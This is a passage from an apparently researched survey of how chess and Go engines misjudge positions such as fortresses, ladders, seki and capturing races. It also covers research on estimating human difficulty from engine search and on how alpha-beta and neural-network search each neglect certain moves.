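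The potential gain is also tiny. Suppose, generously, that a perfect detector saved half a point in one game in a thousand. An engine's average score against an equal opponent would rise from 0.5 to 0.5005, or about a third of an Elo point. If half the games were draws, it would take roughly two million test games to distinguish that gain from luck, and a small loss of speed could cancel it out. Engine authors also test mostly against other engines, which tend to have the same weakness and rarely exploit it.

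Muller, who also took part in Tsvetkov's thread, thought engines could recognise many fortresses with little extra computation on average. An engine already examines the pawns, the kings and the material balance. It could run a slower check only when it found a warning sign, such as more than six interlocked pawns or a side with almost all its strength in one piece. Most positions would never trigger the check.

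Some engines had partial solutions. A forum member called Ferdy gave 45 engines one second each on eight drawn endgames and awarded points for evaluations close to zero. Fire 4 came first with 67% of the points, and only five engines got more than half. A Stockfish version from December 2014, already one of the strongest engines, got 37%. Eight positions are too few for a reliable ranking. All eight also had very few pieces, so special rules for particular endgames could explain much of the difference.

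Even experts can misjudge whether a position is a fortress. Tsvetkov listed a position with a queen against two knights as a draw that his rule would identify, but later in the same thread he noticed that the queen might break in. An engine that applied his rule there could have missed a win.

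## Estimating human difficulty from engine search, 2006 to 2017

A strong engine solves most tactical puzzles almost instantly, including ones that experts fail, so its solving time is a poor guide to how hard they are for people. Guid and Bratko instead looked at how the engine's score and preferred move change as it searches deeper. They treated a score that stays flat as a sign of a fortress, and a preferred move that keeps changing as a sign that people will find the position hard.

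### When the preferred move changes

In 2006, Guid and Bratko first needed to estimate how difficult chess positions are for humans. They were comparing fourteen world champions by measuring how much worse each player's moves scored, on average, than the moves chosen by the program Crafty. José Raúl Capablanca did best by this measure. But a player who steers towards simple positions has fewer chances to go wrong, and Guid and Bratko say in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* that Capablanca tended to do this.

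Their method searches a position to each depth from 2 to 12 half-moves. Whenever the preferred move changes, it adds the gap between the new move's score and the runner-up's. Here is an invented example, with scores in pawns and only the first seven depths:

| Depth | Preferred move | Score | Runner-up's score | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Take a pawn | 1.0 | 0.2 | – |
| 3 | Take a pawn | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
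| 4 | Take a pawn | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | Retreat a rook | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 6 | Retreat a rook | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 7 | Sacrifice a knight | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 8 | Sacrifice a knight | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0 |

The total is 1.4. A player who looks four half-moves ahead will take the pawn, and only one who looks seven ahead will find the sacrifice. If the engine preferred the same move at every depth, the total would be zero, however much the score rose. A switch between two equally good moves also adds nothing, because neither move is a mistake.

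Guid and Bratko (2013), in *Search-Based Estimation of Problem Difficulty for Humans*, proposed a measure of difficulty based on engine search. They found a highly significant link with data from very strong players, though statistical significance does not show that the link is strong. In his thesis, Guid had presented the method as a way to assess the average difficulty of a set of positions, which is easier than rating a single position.

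The method also does badly on tactical puzzles, according to *Computer-based estimation of the difficulty of chess tactical problems* (Stoiljkovikj, 2015). Engines usually find the solution at the shallowest depths, so their preferred move hardly changes as they search deeper, and the method rates nearly every puzzle as easy.

### Meaningful search trees

Stoiljkovikj, working with Guid and Bratko, tried to count the moves a person would have to consider. Experienced players ignore most legal moves, but the knowledge they use to do so would be extremely hard to program. Stoiljkovikj therefore used Stockfish's scores to discard moves and called the remaining moves a "meaningful search tree".

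On the solver's turn, the tree keeps only moves that leave the solver at least two pawns ahead. On the opponent's turn, it keeps the best reply and any other reply within half a pawn of it. The tree stops after five half-moves.

In one hard puzzle, Black has to move an attacked rook but wants to keep it on the e-file, where it attacks a bishop. Several squares look equally good, but only e8 wins, because from there the rook also protects Black's other rook. Black's next move must also be the only winning one. The tree has a single move at each of the first three levels. White then has five sensible replies, each with just one winning answer. The puzzle website Chess Tempo rated it at about 2,016 after 1,656 attempts.

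An easy puzzle, rated about 997, has many more pieces on the board and 38 legal first moves. But the best one scores almost five pawns better than the second best, and by the third move Black is so far ahead that many moves win.

Stoiljkovikj took 17 features from each puzzle. Ten mainly describe the shape of the search tree, such as the number of moves at each level and how often a player has only one good answer. The other seven describe the chess itself, such as how far the pieces travel and how much material each side has.

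The test used 900 Chess Tempo puzzles, divided equally into easy, medium and hard. Stoiljkovikj trained five standard machine-learning methods to sort them, and the best three got 81% right, compared with 33% for guessing. The same three got 79% or 80% with only the tree features, but none of the five got more than 49% with only the chess features.

The 81% figure probably overstates how well the approach works, because the three groups of puzzles were far apart in difficulty. Their average ratings were 1,255, 1,669 and 2,089, and most puzzles were within about 100 points of their group's average, so few were borderline. The results also do not show that knowledge of patterns is unimportant, since the distance a piece travels is a very weak indicator of whether a player will recognise the idea.

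A bigger problem is that the tree leaves out the solver's mistakes, and a tempting mistake often makes a puzzle hard. One of the features is meant to make up for this by counting wrong first moves that have only one good reply. In one of Stoiljkovikj's examples, White can take a bishop immediately, but then Black's knight checks the king and attacks a rook. People who miss that reply will think they have solved the puzzle.

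### Asking players instead

Hristova, Guid and Bratko tested whether chess experts could judge the difficulty of tactical puzzles. Stoiljkovikj reports that the experts found this hard, and that a player's own rating was a poor guide to how well they did it. This may be because someone who sees the answer at once has little idea how others would go wrong.

Averaging several players' judgements of difficulty seems to make them more accurate. The later study *Predicting Problem Difficulty in Chess* applied a program trained on meaningful search trees to puzzles that players had both solved and judged. The program's estimates matched the puzzles' Chess Tempo ratings well and also matched the players' average judgement. Individual players may misjudge puzzles in different directions, so some of their errors cancel out in the average.

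### Depth and complexity in tournament games

Real games contain far more decisions than puzzle collections, but those decisions have no difficulty ratings. In *Quantifying Depth and Complexity of Thinking and Knowledge*, Biswas and Regan (2015) analysed about 92,000 moves by tournament players rated 2,200 to 2,700. They used Stockfish to score the legal moves at every depth from 1 to 19.

Their simplest measure is a move's swing, which is large if the move looks bad at first and good later. Let δ(d) be how far the move trails the best move at depth d, scaled down when one side is far ahead. Then

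swing = the sum of δ(d) − δ(19) over all depths d from 1 to 19.

The move that is best at depth 19 has a δ(19) of zero. If it trails by 0.8 at each of the first five depths and is best at every later depth, its swing is 4.

When the best move had a swing below 1, players rated 2,700 chose it 72% of the time and players rated 2,200 chose it 62% of the time. In the group with the largest swings, the figures fell to 29% and 21%. The gap between the two groups of positions was about 40 percentage points, compared with about 10 between the two groups of players.

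Biswas and Regan also define the complexity of a whole position. They compare the engine's scores for all the moves at each depth with those at the next, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and gives little weight to bad moves. Complexity is 1 minus the average correlation. A position's relative depth is roughly the depth by which half of the changes in its scores have happened, with later changes counting for more. Its difficulty is

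difficulty = complexity × relative depth.

A position with a complexity of 0.3 and a relative depth of 12 has a difficulty of 3.6. The 2,200-rated players found the engine's move in 85% of positions with a difficulty below 1, while the 2,700-rated players found it in only 40% of positions with a difficulty of 4 or more.

These figures count any move except Stockfish's first choice as a miss, even one that is nearly as good. That may make positions with several good moves look harder than they are. Biswas and Regan also say they haven't separated the effects of their measures.

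They applied the same analysis to the 2013 World Blitz Championship, where players had three minutes per game plus two seconds per move. The players' ratings averaged 2,611, but they matched the engine only about as well as players rated 1,800 to 2,100 would at normal speed. This drop is much larger than the one Gobet and Simon found for the grandmaster who faced several opponents at once, and it counts against the idea that strong players rely mostly on quick recognition.

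In *Depth of Satisficing*, Regan (2015) looks at when players stop thinking. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" for accepting an option that seems good enough instead of searching for the best. Regan's example is a mistake by Vladimir Kramnik in the 2008 world championship match against Viswanathan Anand. Kramnik captured on d4 with a knight, and Stockfish scored the capture favourably from depth 9 to depth 14. At depth 15 the engine found Anand's refutation, a surprising knight move. The depth of satisficing for the mistake is therefore 14, the last depth at which it looked good.

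Regan and Biswas extended this idea to averages over many mistakes, using more than a million moves from games played between 2010 and 2014. The average search depth needed to expose a mistake rose steadily with rating, from near zero for novices to just above 10 for the best players. It was lower for moves 26 to 40, when players are often short of time, than for moves 9 to 25. Players can avoid a shallow trap by recognising it, so a depth of 10 doesn't mean that they calculate ten half-moves ahead.

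### Endgames with known answers

All of these measures depend on an engine's evaluations, which can be wrong. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) avoided this problem in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* by studying positions with at most six pieces, including kings and pawns. Programmers have built databases, called tablebases, that give the result of every such position with perfect play. They compute these results by working backwards from finished positions, such as checkmates.

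Anderson and colleagues define a blunder as a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They took 24.6 million decisions from games on the Free Internet Chess Server, mostly by amateurs, and 880,000 from games between top players. They left out positions that were already lost, because a player can't blunder there.

Their main measure of difficulty is blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are blunders. If 18 of 20 moves are blunders, it is 0.9. Real players do much better than chance, and a simple formula roughly fits how much better. Suppose a player is c times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder. With a blunder potential of β, the chance of a blunder is

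β / (c − (c − 1)β).

The best-fitting value of c was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. At a blunder potential of 0.5, the formula gives a blunder rate of about 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the top players. At 0.9, the rates are about 38% and 8%. Time limits may explain some of the gap between the two groups, since many of the amateur games were very fast.

Among amateurs rated 1,200 to 1,800, raising the blunder potential by 0.2 increased the blunder rate more than a 600-point drop in rating did. In three-minute games, the blunder rate rose sharply when a player was almost out of time, but it hardly changed with the time remaining when the player had more than ten seconds left. Players also blundered more on moves they spent longer on, presumably because they think longer when they don't know what to do.

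Anderson and colleagues then trained a program to predict blunders, using a sample in which half the decisions were blunders. Its accuracy was 75% with features of the position and 73% with blunder potential alone. It was 55% with only the two players' ratings and 53% with only the time left. Adding ratings or time to the position's features made no difference.

They also gave chess players a version of this task. Each question showed two positions, with the players' ratings and remaining time, and asked in which one White had blundered. About 720 people gave roughly 6,000 answers and were right 69% of the time, against 79% for the program. The program had the advantage of a tablebase, but the result fits the Ljubljana finding that players are only moderately good at judging what others will find hard.

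Skill does matter once the position is fixed. For 25 positions that each had more than 500 blunders, a player's rating alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy. Stronger players usually did better, but in some common positions they did no better than weak players, and in a few they did worse. In the examples Anderson and colleagues show of stronger players doing worse, the player to move had a forced win and couldn't lose, so a deliberate gamble doesn't explain the errors. Even simple endgames therefore have no single order of difficulty for all human players.

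### Where engine-based measures break down

Search-based measures can badly overrate the difficulty of a problem that people solve by recognition. In a smothered mate, for example, a player gives up the queen so that a knight can checkmate a king hemmed in by its own pieces. A very shallow search registers only the loss of the queen, so the preferred move changes abruptly when the search reaches the checkmate. Guid and Bratko's method would add a large amount to its difficulty estimate for that change, but a club player who knows the pattern may see the combination at once.

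The size of this error should depend on the player. A search-based measure may work quite well for fairly strong players like those in *Search Versus Knowledge in Human Problem Solving* (2016), the Ljubljana study in which the successful players differed from the others in their skill at calculation. It is likely to do worse for beginners, who may never notice the idea they need to calculate.

Quiet positions cause the opposite error. If the engine's preferred move and scores never change, Guid and Bratko's method gives a difficulty of zero, and Biswas and Regan's gives one close to zero. But they can also stay the same because the engine has missed something, as Rybka did in the pawn breakthrough that Guid and Bratko studied. A method that stops at depth 12 would rate that position as easy.

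A meaningful search tree does no better with a fortress. In the locked position where White has two extra rooks, simple piece values put White more than two pawns ahead after any of the 20 legal moves, even one that gives away a rook. The tree would keep all 20 as winning moves, making the drawn position look like a very easy win. Tablebases would give the right result, but the position has 20 pieces, and Anderson and colleagues' tablebases could handle only six.

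## Ladders, seki and capturing races in computer Go from 2006

Tablebases give the true result of small chess endgames. Nobody can build one for a full-sized Go board, but Go players can work out many local fights exactly. They learn to read ladders, seki and capturing races early, yet all three caused trouble for Go programs, including some that beat professionals.

### How players read the three fights

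In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, leaving it with one liberty after each move. In the diagrams below, Black's stones are X and White's are O, and the columns skip the letter I, as is usual in Go. In the left diagram, White's stone on C7 has one liberty, at D7.

```
   Start                      21 moves later
9  . . . . . . . . .       9  . . . . . . . . .
8  . . X X . . . . .       8  . . X X . . . . .
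7  . X O . . . . . .       7  . X O O X . . . .
6  . . X . . . . . .       6  . . X O O X . . .
5  . . . . . . . . .       5  . . . X O O X . .
4  . . . . . . . . .       4  . . . . X O O X .
3  . . . . . . . . .       3  . . . . . X O O X
2  . . . . . . . . .       2  . . . . . . X O O
1  . . . . . . . . .       1  . . . . . . . X .
   A B C D E F G H J          A B C D E F G H J
```

White extends to D7 and has two liberties. Black takes one away at E7, White extends to D6, and so on down the board. At the edge White runs out of room, and Black captures twelve stones by playing J1. But if White had started with an extra stone on G3, the group would have connected to it and gained three liberties, too many for Black to continue the ladder. A stone like this is called a ladder breaker.

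A ladder takes four moves for each row it descends, so one that crosses twelve rows of a full-sized board takes 48. The stone that breaks it may be in the opposite corner. The pattern repeats, so a person doesn't need to imagine all 48 moves and can usually follow the diagonal by eye to see what stands in the way. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) counts ladders among the first things beginners learn.

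A seki is a standoff in which two groups both live because neither player can attack without losing their own group. In this example, the outer stones belong to groups that are already safe.

```
4  . X X X O O .
3  . X O O X O .
2  . X O . X O .
1  . X O . X O .
   A B C D E F G
```

White's four inner stones and Black's three share two liberties, D1 and D2. If Black plays on either point, White plays on the other and captures the black stones. If White goes first, Black captures the white ones. Both players therefore leave the position alone. Beginners usually learn about seki soon after eyes, because it is an exception to the rule that a group needs two eyes to live.

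In a capturing race, each player tries to capture the other's group before their own runs out of liberties. The outer stones are again safe.

```
3  X X X X X O O O O
2  X O O O O X X X O
1  X . . . O X . . O
   A B C D E F G H J
```

White's inner group has three liberties (B1, C1 and D1) and Black's has two (G1 and H1). If Black starts by filling B1, White fills H1, Black fills C1, and White captures four stones by playing G1. White wins even though Black moved first. If the groups had the same number of liberties, whoever moved first would win.

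Shared liberties and eyes make capturing races harder to count, so players tend to learn them later than ladders. *A Classification of Semeai with Approach Moves* (2016) cites a chapter on winning capturing races from *The Second Book of Go*.

### Why random playouts get these fights wrong

In 2006, Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone won the 9×9 event at the Computer Olympiad in Turin. *Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search* describes this win as the breakthrough for MCTS in Go. Such programs evaluated positions by playing random or nearly random moves to the end of the game.

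Playouts work well when the two sides' random mistakes roughly cancel out, but badly when a result depends on a player finding the only correct reply several times in a row, or on both players avoiding a particular spot.

The seki above shows the second problem. Players in a playout normally can't fill their own eyes, but D1 and D2 aren't eyes, so one of them eventually plays there. Nearly every playout ends with one of the two groups dead, and each group dies about half the time. If the game depends on those stones, the program's estimate will stay close to 50% however many playouts it runs, even if the seki makes the result certain.

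White has three liberties to Black's two in the capturing race and is certain to win with correct play. If each liberty lost in random play is equally likely to come from either group, Black's two will run out before White's three in 11 cases out of 16, so the playouts give White a 69% chance. With nine liberties against eight, the side with nine is still certain to win with correct play, but the same calculation gives it only a 60% chance.

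Tree search can correct these estimates by finding the right replies. But a race with eight or nine liberties takes about sixteen moves, and the program also has to consider moves elsewhere on the board. In *On Semeai Detection in Monte-Carlo Go*, Graf, Schaefers and Platzner attribute the weakness to this need for deep lines of correct play, and note that the weakness is especially serious when several races occur at once.

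### Testing the limits of playouts

In *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*, Huang and Müller tested ten leading programs from 2012 and 2013 on 9×9 boards. They ran nine of them with 1,000 to 128,000 playouts.

One test had 33 positions with a seki, in which White could win by playing a correct move or, in some cases, by passing. At their best settings, Zen and Steenvreter solved all 33, The Many Faces of Go solved 32 and Crazy Stone solved 30. All four had a lot of built-in Go knowledge. Fuego, which had won a major computer tournament in 2010, had no knowledge of seki in its playouts and failed about half the positions. Extra playouts helped most programs only slightly, but Aya improved from 27 correct answers with 1,000 playouts to 32 with 128,000.

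The other test came from a game that Fuego lost to a professional, Ping-Chiang Chou, in Barcelona in 2010. White had two groups that any competent player could keep alive. Chou considered the game over at move 12, but Fuego estimated its chances of winning at near 50% for another thirty moves, because its playouts often killed one of the groups.

Huang and Müller explain this with a simple calculation. If the playouts handle each of two separate fights correctly 60% of the time, White survives both in only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of them. The program then gives Black a 64% chance of winning a position that is lost for Black. It would correctly favour White if there were only one fight, but with two, the playouts must handle each correctly more than about 71% of the time.

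Huang and Müller built 15 positions with two such groups, all lost for Black, and recorded seven programs' estimates of Black's chance of winning. Most of the programs failed more than half the positions, even when an estimate of 50% or less counted as a pass. Fuego never gave Black 30% or less, even with 128,000 playouts. Most programs did much better when Huang and Müller added a few stones to make one group completely solid, which left only one fight to resolve. Zen did best and solved most of the original positions too. Its developers had described its playouts as slow but very well informed.

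The comparison is somewhat unfair to Fuego, because Huang and Müller adjusted the difficulty so that Fuego's search could usually resolve one fight but not two. They also left testing capturing races for later work. But the results support their main claim that better playouts helped far more than additional ones.

### AlphaGo and move 78

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) explains that the AlphaGo version that played Lee Sedol in 2016 still used playouts, but combined them with a value network. AlphaGo won the first three games. In the fourth, it was ahead when Lee, playing White, placed move 78 between two black stones in the centre.

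DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, reported during the game that AlphaGo had made its mistake on the next move, when its value network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. The estimate did not collapse until around move 87. AlphaGo then played several moves that looked plainly bad to the commentators and eventually resigned.

Move 78 surprised the professionals who were watching, and later analysis found that it shouldn't have worked against the best reply, so it isn't a good example of a position that people find easy. AlphaGo's bad moves afterwards are a better example, since much weaker players could see that they achieved nothing. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* gives a general reason for such moves in later programs trained like AlphaZero. A program that chooses moves only by its chance of winning has little basis for choosing between them once they all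 seem to lose. The same fault may explain AlphaGo's play, but a single game can't establish that.

### Learning ladders from self-play

AlphaGo Zero, a later DeepMind program, learned only from self-play and used no random playouts. Its network received the positions of the stones but no information about liberties or ladders. According to Silver and colleagues, it discovered capturing races and many other standard ideas, but understood ladders, which human beginners learn early, only "much later in training".

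Researchers at Facebook saw the same thing when they rebuilt the method as ELF OpenGo. An early version won all 20 of its games against four top professionals, but its estimated winning chances sometimes dropped suddenly. Tian and colleagues give ladders as an example of the weaknesses involved. The professionals gained an advantage from these weaknesses but couldn't hold it until the end.

Tian and colleagues collected 100 games with ladders from a server where the early version had played, and took the decisive position from each. They trained a new network and tested it on these positions at many stages. Its ladder play generally improved, but got worse for a while whenever they reduced the size of the training adjustments. It still made mistakes late in training. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits generally helped, but didn't eliminate them. These were difficult positions from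 the program's own games, so its error rate on them would overstate how often it misread ladders in general.

### Why something so simple is hard to learn

In a ladder, the player being chased has one move that keeps the group alive, and the attacker has two ways to continue. A short program that examines only these moves can read an ordinary ladder almost instantly. MCTS doesn't start with this restriction, so it also searches other moves.

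A ladder's length makes this worse. Facebook AI (2019) points out that a sequence of correct moves can be unlikely even if each move is likely. If the policy network gives each correct move a probability of 90%, the probability of choosing 30 in a row is 0.9^30, or about 4%. MCTS does better than this figure suggests because it returns to promising lines instead of starting afresh each time. But until the search gets close to the ladder breaker or the edge of the board, it depends on a value network whose evaluation of the ladder may be wrong.

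Ladders are difficult for the network because the result can depend on a stone far away. These networks process the board in layers, and each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. In the Leela Zero network, an open copy of AlphaGo Zero, a block of two layers can carry information at most two points in any direction, according to *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, so nine blocks would be enough to cross a 19×19 board. ELF OpenGo had 20 blocks, so it could in principle take the far corner into account, but it still had to learn to do so.

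Self-play may also be a poor way to learn ladders. If neither side can read them, a ladder that decides the game is won largely by luck, so the results don't consistently reward one way of playing it. A network can learn about living groups from small examples before large ones, but a ladder that is almost long enough to reach a breaker looks just like one with no breaker. Tian and colleagues suspect that their network memorised particular situations instead of learning the general rule.

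Leela Zero's network seems to have learned more than that. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* tested it on 50 pairs of generated positions, which varied in where the ladder started, how long it was and where the breaker was. Without search, the network's typical probability for the move that continued the ladder was 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one.

The study also found that the network stored much of this judgement in a single feature in its first five layers. When that feature's values from the position with a breaker were inserted while the network processed the position without one, they produced about 80% of the change that the breaker itself would have caused. A network can therefore learn to read simple ladders across different parts of the board. But the test used one attacking colour and very simple breakers, and measured average preferences, so Leela Zero could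 still misread more complicated ladders in real games.

### Giving KataGo the answers

KataGo's author, David Wu, took a more direct approach, described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). Ordinary code reads the ladders first and gives the results to the network as part of its input. The code marks stones that the opponent can capture by a series of unavoidable ataris, and moves that would capture the opponent's stones this way. Other inputs mark stones with one, two or three liberties and areas that are permanently safe.

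Wu tested these inputs by training a version without them and without two minor rules about passing. After about two days of training, it was rated 161 Elo points lower than the full version, which reached the same strength in about two-thirds of the time. This shows that the extra information speeds up learning, but Wu removed the inputs and rules together and didn't measure ladder mistakes separately.

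The liberty inputs are the same for stones with four liberties and stones with twelve, so the network has to compute the difference itself in a long capturing race. A simple count of liberties can also be misleading. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* gives the example of a group with two liberties, one of which is an eye. If the opponent needs a preparatory move before safely filling the other, capturing the group takes three moves, so it effectively has three liberties in a race.

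### Training on unusual positions

KataGo's developers also tried to fix weaknesses by changing which positions it trained on. In 2019, Wu used Problem 120 from *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese problem collection of 1713. This famous problem involves capturing races between huge groups in which a single liberty can matter. Existing programs, including KataGo, missed many of the key moves.

Wu trained KataGo for another week, starting about 70% of its games from the problem or variations of it. He didn't give the program any information about which moves people thought were best. By the end it had found most of the surprising human ideas, including a very strange move it discovered only in the last few days, and had suggested three new moves. The best known human solution had Black winning by three points, but KataGo's main line had White winning by one or two.

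This was a substantial improvement on one problem, but it took a week on 28 graphics processors. Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu did the work, says KataGo's estimates were still badly wrong in a few lines. In some, it needed tens of thousands of playouts to settle on what seemed to be the right moves.

The developers later used a broader mixture of positions, partly to improve KataGo's handling of the Flying Dagger, an extremely complicated corner opening associated with the professional Mi Yuting. According to KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, between 5% and 10% of the training data used human games and other outside sources for starting positions or hints. A hint directed more of the search to an unexpected move that might be good. KataGo still played the games itself. The developers hoped the new networks would cope better with unfamiliar positions, but hadn't tested this. They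 warned the networks might be slightly weaker in ordinary self-play, because they had to learn about shapes that seldom arose there.

### Mirror Go and large groups

In mirror Go, one player copies the other's moves on the opposite side of the centre point. White normally receives 7.5 extra points, called komi, for moving second. If White copies Black until the board is full and Black takes the centre, Black is one point ahead on the board but loses by 6.5 after komi.

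A person soon notices that the opponent is copying their moves and can plan to use the centre to break the symmetry. An engine that chooses each move as if its opponent were playing normally has no basis for such a plan, and an engine trained on its own games will have encountered almost no copying.

KataGo has special code for mirror Go that biases it towards moves that deal with the copying. The bias is stronger in harder cases, such as when Black is copying and receives the extra points. By default, this bias applies only when KataGo is playing a game, because it would distort the winning chances shown in analysis. Some programs that run KataGo play the top move from its analysis, so they can miss this protection.

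Large groups are a less artificial problem. The same comment that explains how to count liberties in a race cites positions where Leela Zero failed to detect that a large group was in atari, or that a certain move would put it in atari. A beginner can check this by looking for empty points along the edge of the group, although it may take a while. The commenter suspects that the network has learned many rules of thumb that nearly always work instead of a correct method of counting. Cyclic groups are a related case. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, lightvector recalls testing several other programs when this weakness came to light, around 2020 or 2021, and finding that they had it too.

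### What it takes to prove an answer

KataGo's answer to the *Igo Hatsuyoron* problem is only an estimate. An exact solver can find the best score for some specially constructed endgames, and Husna and Müller (2024) use one in *Analysing KataGo* to compare KataGo with perfect play. Programs can also prove their answers to life-and-death problems, which ask whether a group can survive.

To prove that a group lives, a solver needs to find only one good move each time the defender plays, but it must have an answer to every move by the attacker. On a full-sized board, most of those moves are too far away to matter. Older solvers needed a person to mark the relevant area. Marking too much slowed the search, and marking too little could make the answer wrong.

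*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines a method that finds this area automatically. Whenever the solver proves a win, it records the area of the board on which the proof depends. If the attacker plays outside that area, the same defence still works, so the solver can treat all those moves as a pass.

The solver proved 68 of 106 problems from a well-known book within five minutes each. An earlier method had solved only 11. A second version of the solver, which reused a proof whenever the same pattern of stones appeared in a zone, proved 83. It did not solve the other 23 within the time limit, although each concerned the fate of particular stones rather than a whole game.

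The solver's neural network could also be confidently wrong. In two of the problems, a player lets the opponent capture some stones, then plays in the vacated space to capture the opponent's stones in return. In one of these, Black can live, but after an early move the network rated the position 0.99 in White's favour, on a scale from −1 to 1. Search eventually corrected the error. The first solver examined about 522,000 positions to prove the answer, and the second about 47,000. Shih and colleagues suggest that such patterns may have been too rare in the training data.

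In two other problems, the solvers found a first move different from the book's answer. One was a valid alternative that the book didn't give. The other kept the group alive but secured less territory, and the book counted it as a failure. The solver did not account for territory, because its only goal was to make at least one of the specified stones safe.

Its definition of safety also requires that the opponent couldn't capture a group even by playing any number of moves in a row. Neither inner group in the seki shown earlier qualifies, because an opponent who played both D1 and D2 would capture it. A solver with this definition can't use a seki to prove that a group lives, even though a beginner can see that neither player should play there.

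## How alpha-beta and neural-network chess engines fail differently, 2017 to 2026

In late 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero played 100 chess games against Stockfish, the leading alpha-beta engine, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026, *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*). That score of 64 out of 100 corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points. The two programs ran on very different hardware, so the result is only a rough comparison of the methods.

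Stockfish still used a hand-written evaluation. Neither its alpha-beta search nor AlphaZero's MCTS can examine every line of play, and each neglects different moves, so the two kinds of engine tend to fail in different positions.

### Leela and Stockfish's own network

DeepMind never released AlphaZero. In January 2018, volunteers launched Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open copy that learned from self-play on their computers. The project's *Achilles heel of Chess engines* (2018) rated Leela's judgement of positions far above that of older engines, but rated its tactics lower because the older engines' alpha-beta search follows forcing lines more deeply.

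The two designs were soon about equally strong. In the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an online competition, the two best engines of each season play a final, now normally of 100 games. Stockfish beat Leela 50.5–49.5 in the final that ended in February 2019. Leela won their next two finals, 53.5–46.5 in 2019 and 52.5–47.5 in 2020.

Stockfish also adopted a neural network in version 12, released in September 2020. The design, called an "efficiently updatable neural network" (NNUE), came from shogi programs. The network's first layer holds a list of numbers for each piece on each square and adds up the lists for the pieces on the board. When a piece moves, the engine usually subtracts one list and adds another instead of adding them all up again. The remaining layers are tiny, so the network is fast enough for alpha-beta search on an ordinary processor. Ben-Moshe and Genesove cite press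 estimates that Stockfish 12 was about 130 rating points stronger than its predecessor. The three releases before it had each gained about 50.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, measured how much search each design needs to play equally well. They set Leela to examine 400 nodes per move, then adjusted Stockfish's node count until it scored about half the points in matches of at least 1,000 games. Stockfish needed about 4.1 million nodes per move with its old evaluation. With its neural network it needed about 81,000, about a fiftieth as many but still about 200 times Leela's 400.

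### What alpha-beta engines skip

Stockfish can search so many nodes partly because it takes shortcuts. In one of them, null-move pruning, the engine has the side to move pass, which the rules of chess forbid, and searches the resulting position a few half-moves less deeply than usual. If that side still stands so well that the opponent would have avoided the position, the engine skips the rest of the line. This is nearly always right, because a real move should be at least as good as a pass.

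It is wrong in zugzwang. In this position, each king guards its own pawn and attacks the other.

```
8  . . . . . . . .
7  . . . . . . . .
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . . . p K . .
4  . . . k P . . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  . . . . . . . .
1  . . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

Suppose an engine playing Black can reach a position where whoever has to move loses a pawn and the game. If it is White's turn, Black wins. But null-move pruning lets White pass in the search, so Black has to move and loses the pawn. The engine therefore scores the position as good for White, skips White's real moves and rejects the winning line.

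Engines avoid this mistake by turning the shortcut off when the player to move has only a king and pawns. Zugzwang is rarer but still possible when there are other pieces on the board, and the shortcut usually stays on in those positions. Some engines then check the result with an ordinary search before using it.

Another shortcut, late move reduction, saves time on quiet moves. The engine sorts the legal moves, putting captures and moves that have done well elsewhere in the search near the top. It searches the quiet moves near the bottom less deeply. If one of them still beats the best move so far, the engine searches it again at full depth.

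These reductions work well when a move's benefit appears early, but they add up over a long plan. Suppose an engine searches to a depth of 24 half-moves and subtracts three half-moves for each quiet move it ranks low. A plan with four such moves loses 12 half-moves, so the engine follows it only half as far as it would a series of captures. The reductions may help explain why Rybka's normal search missed Guid and Bratko's pawn breakthrough.

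Klein gives a milder example from a game that Max Euwe played in 1927. White's best move is a quiet pawn push to d5, which wins no material but gives White much more space in the centre. Stockfish 12, the first version with a neural network, at first rates developing a knight more highly and takes some time to switch to d5, so the network didn't remove the delay entirely.

An engine that does not plan can also lose to a long plan. In a 2008 online game, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura reached a locked position in which Rybka had more material. Klein explains that Rybka avoided repeating moves because its score showed it ahead. It eventually made a bad move to keep the game going, and Nakamura won after more than 174 moves. A better evaluation helps in such games because it can score the first steps of a plan as good or bad before the search reaches the outcome.

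### What a policy network hides

An engine like Leela has no need to skip moves by rule, because its policy network steers the search away from most of them. At each position in the tree, the search picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the move's prior, the probability the policy network gave it before the search. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and n is the number that tried this move. The constant c sets how much the engine explores. The second part of the formula is a bonus that grows as the engine tries other moves and shrinks each time it tries this one.

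Suppose c is 2, the winning move has a prior of 0.0005, and the engine initially values that move 0.3 below the best alternative. The engine hasn't tried the move yet, so n is 0 and the bonus is 2 × 0.0005 × √N, or 0.001 × √N. The engine will try the move only when the bonus exceeds 0.3. That requires √N to exceed 300, so the first try comes after about 90,000 simulations.

The search may need to try the move more than once. The bonus halves after the first try, so if the move still looks 0.3 worse, the second try comes at about 360,000 simulations and the third at about 810,000. A sacrifice that works only after several exact moves could go unnoticed for a very long time. But if the value network rates the new position as winning on the first try, Q jumps and the search immediately favors the move. A long delay therefore requires errors from both parts of the network.

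The delay depends strongly on the prior. With a prior of 1% instead of 0.05%, the engine would first try the move after about 225 simulations.

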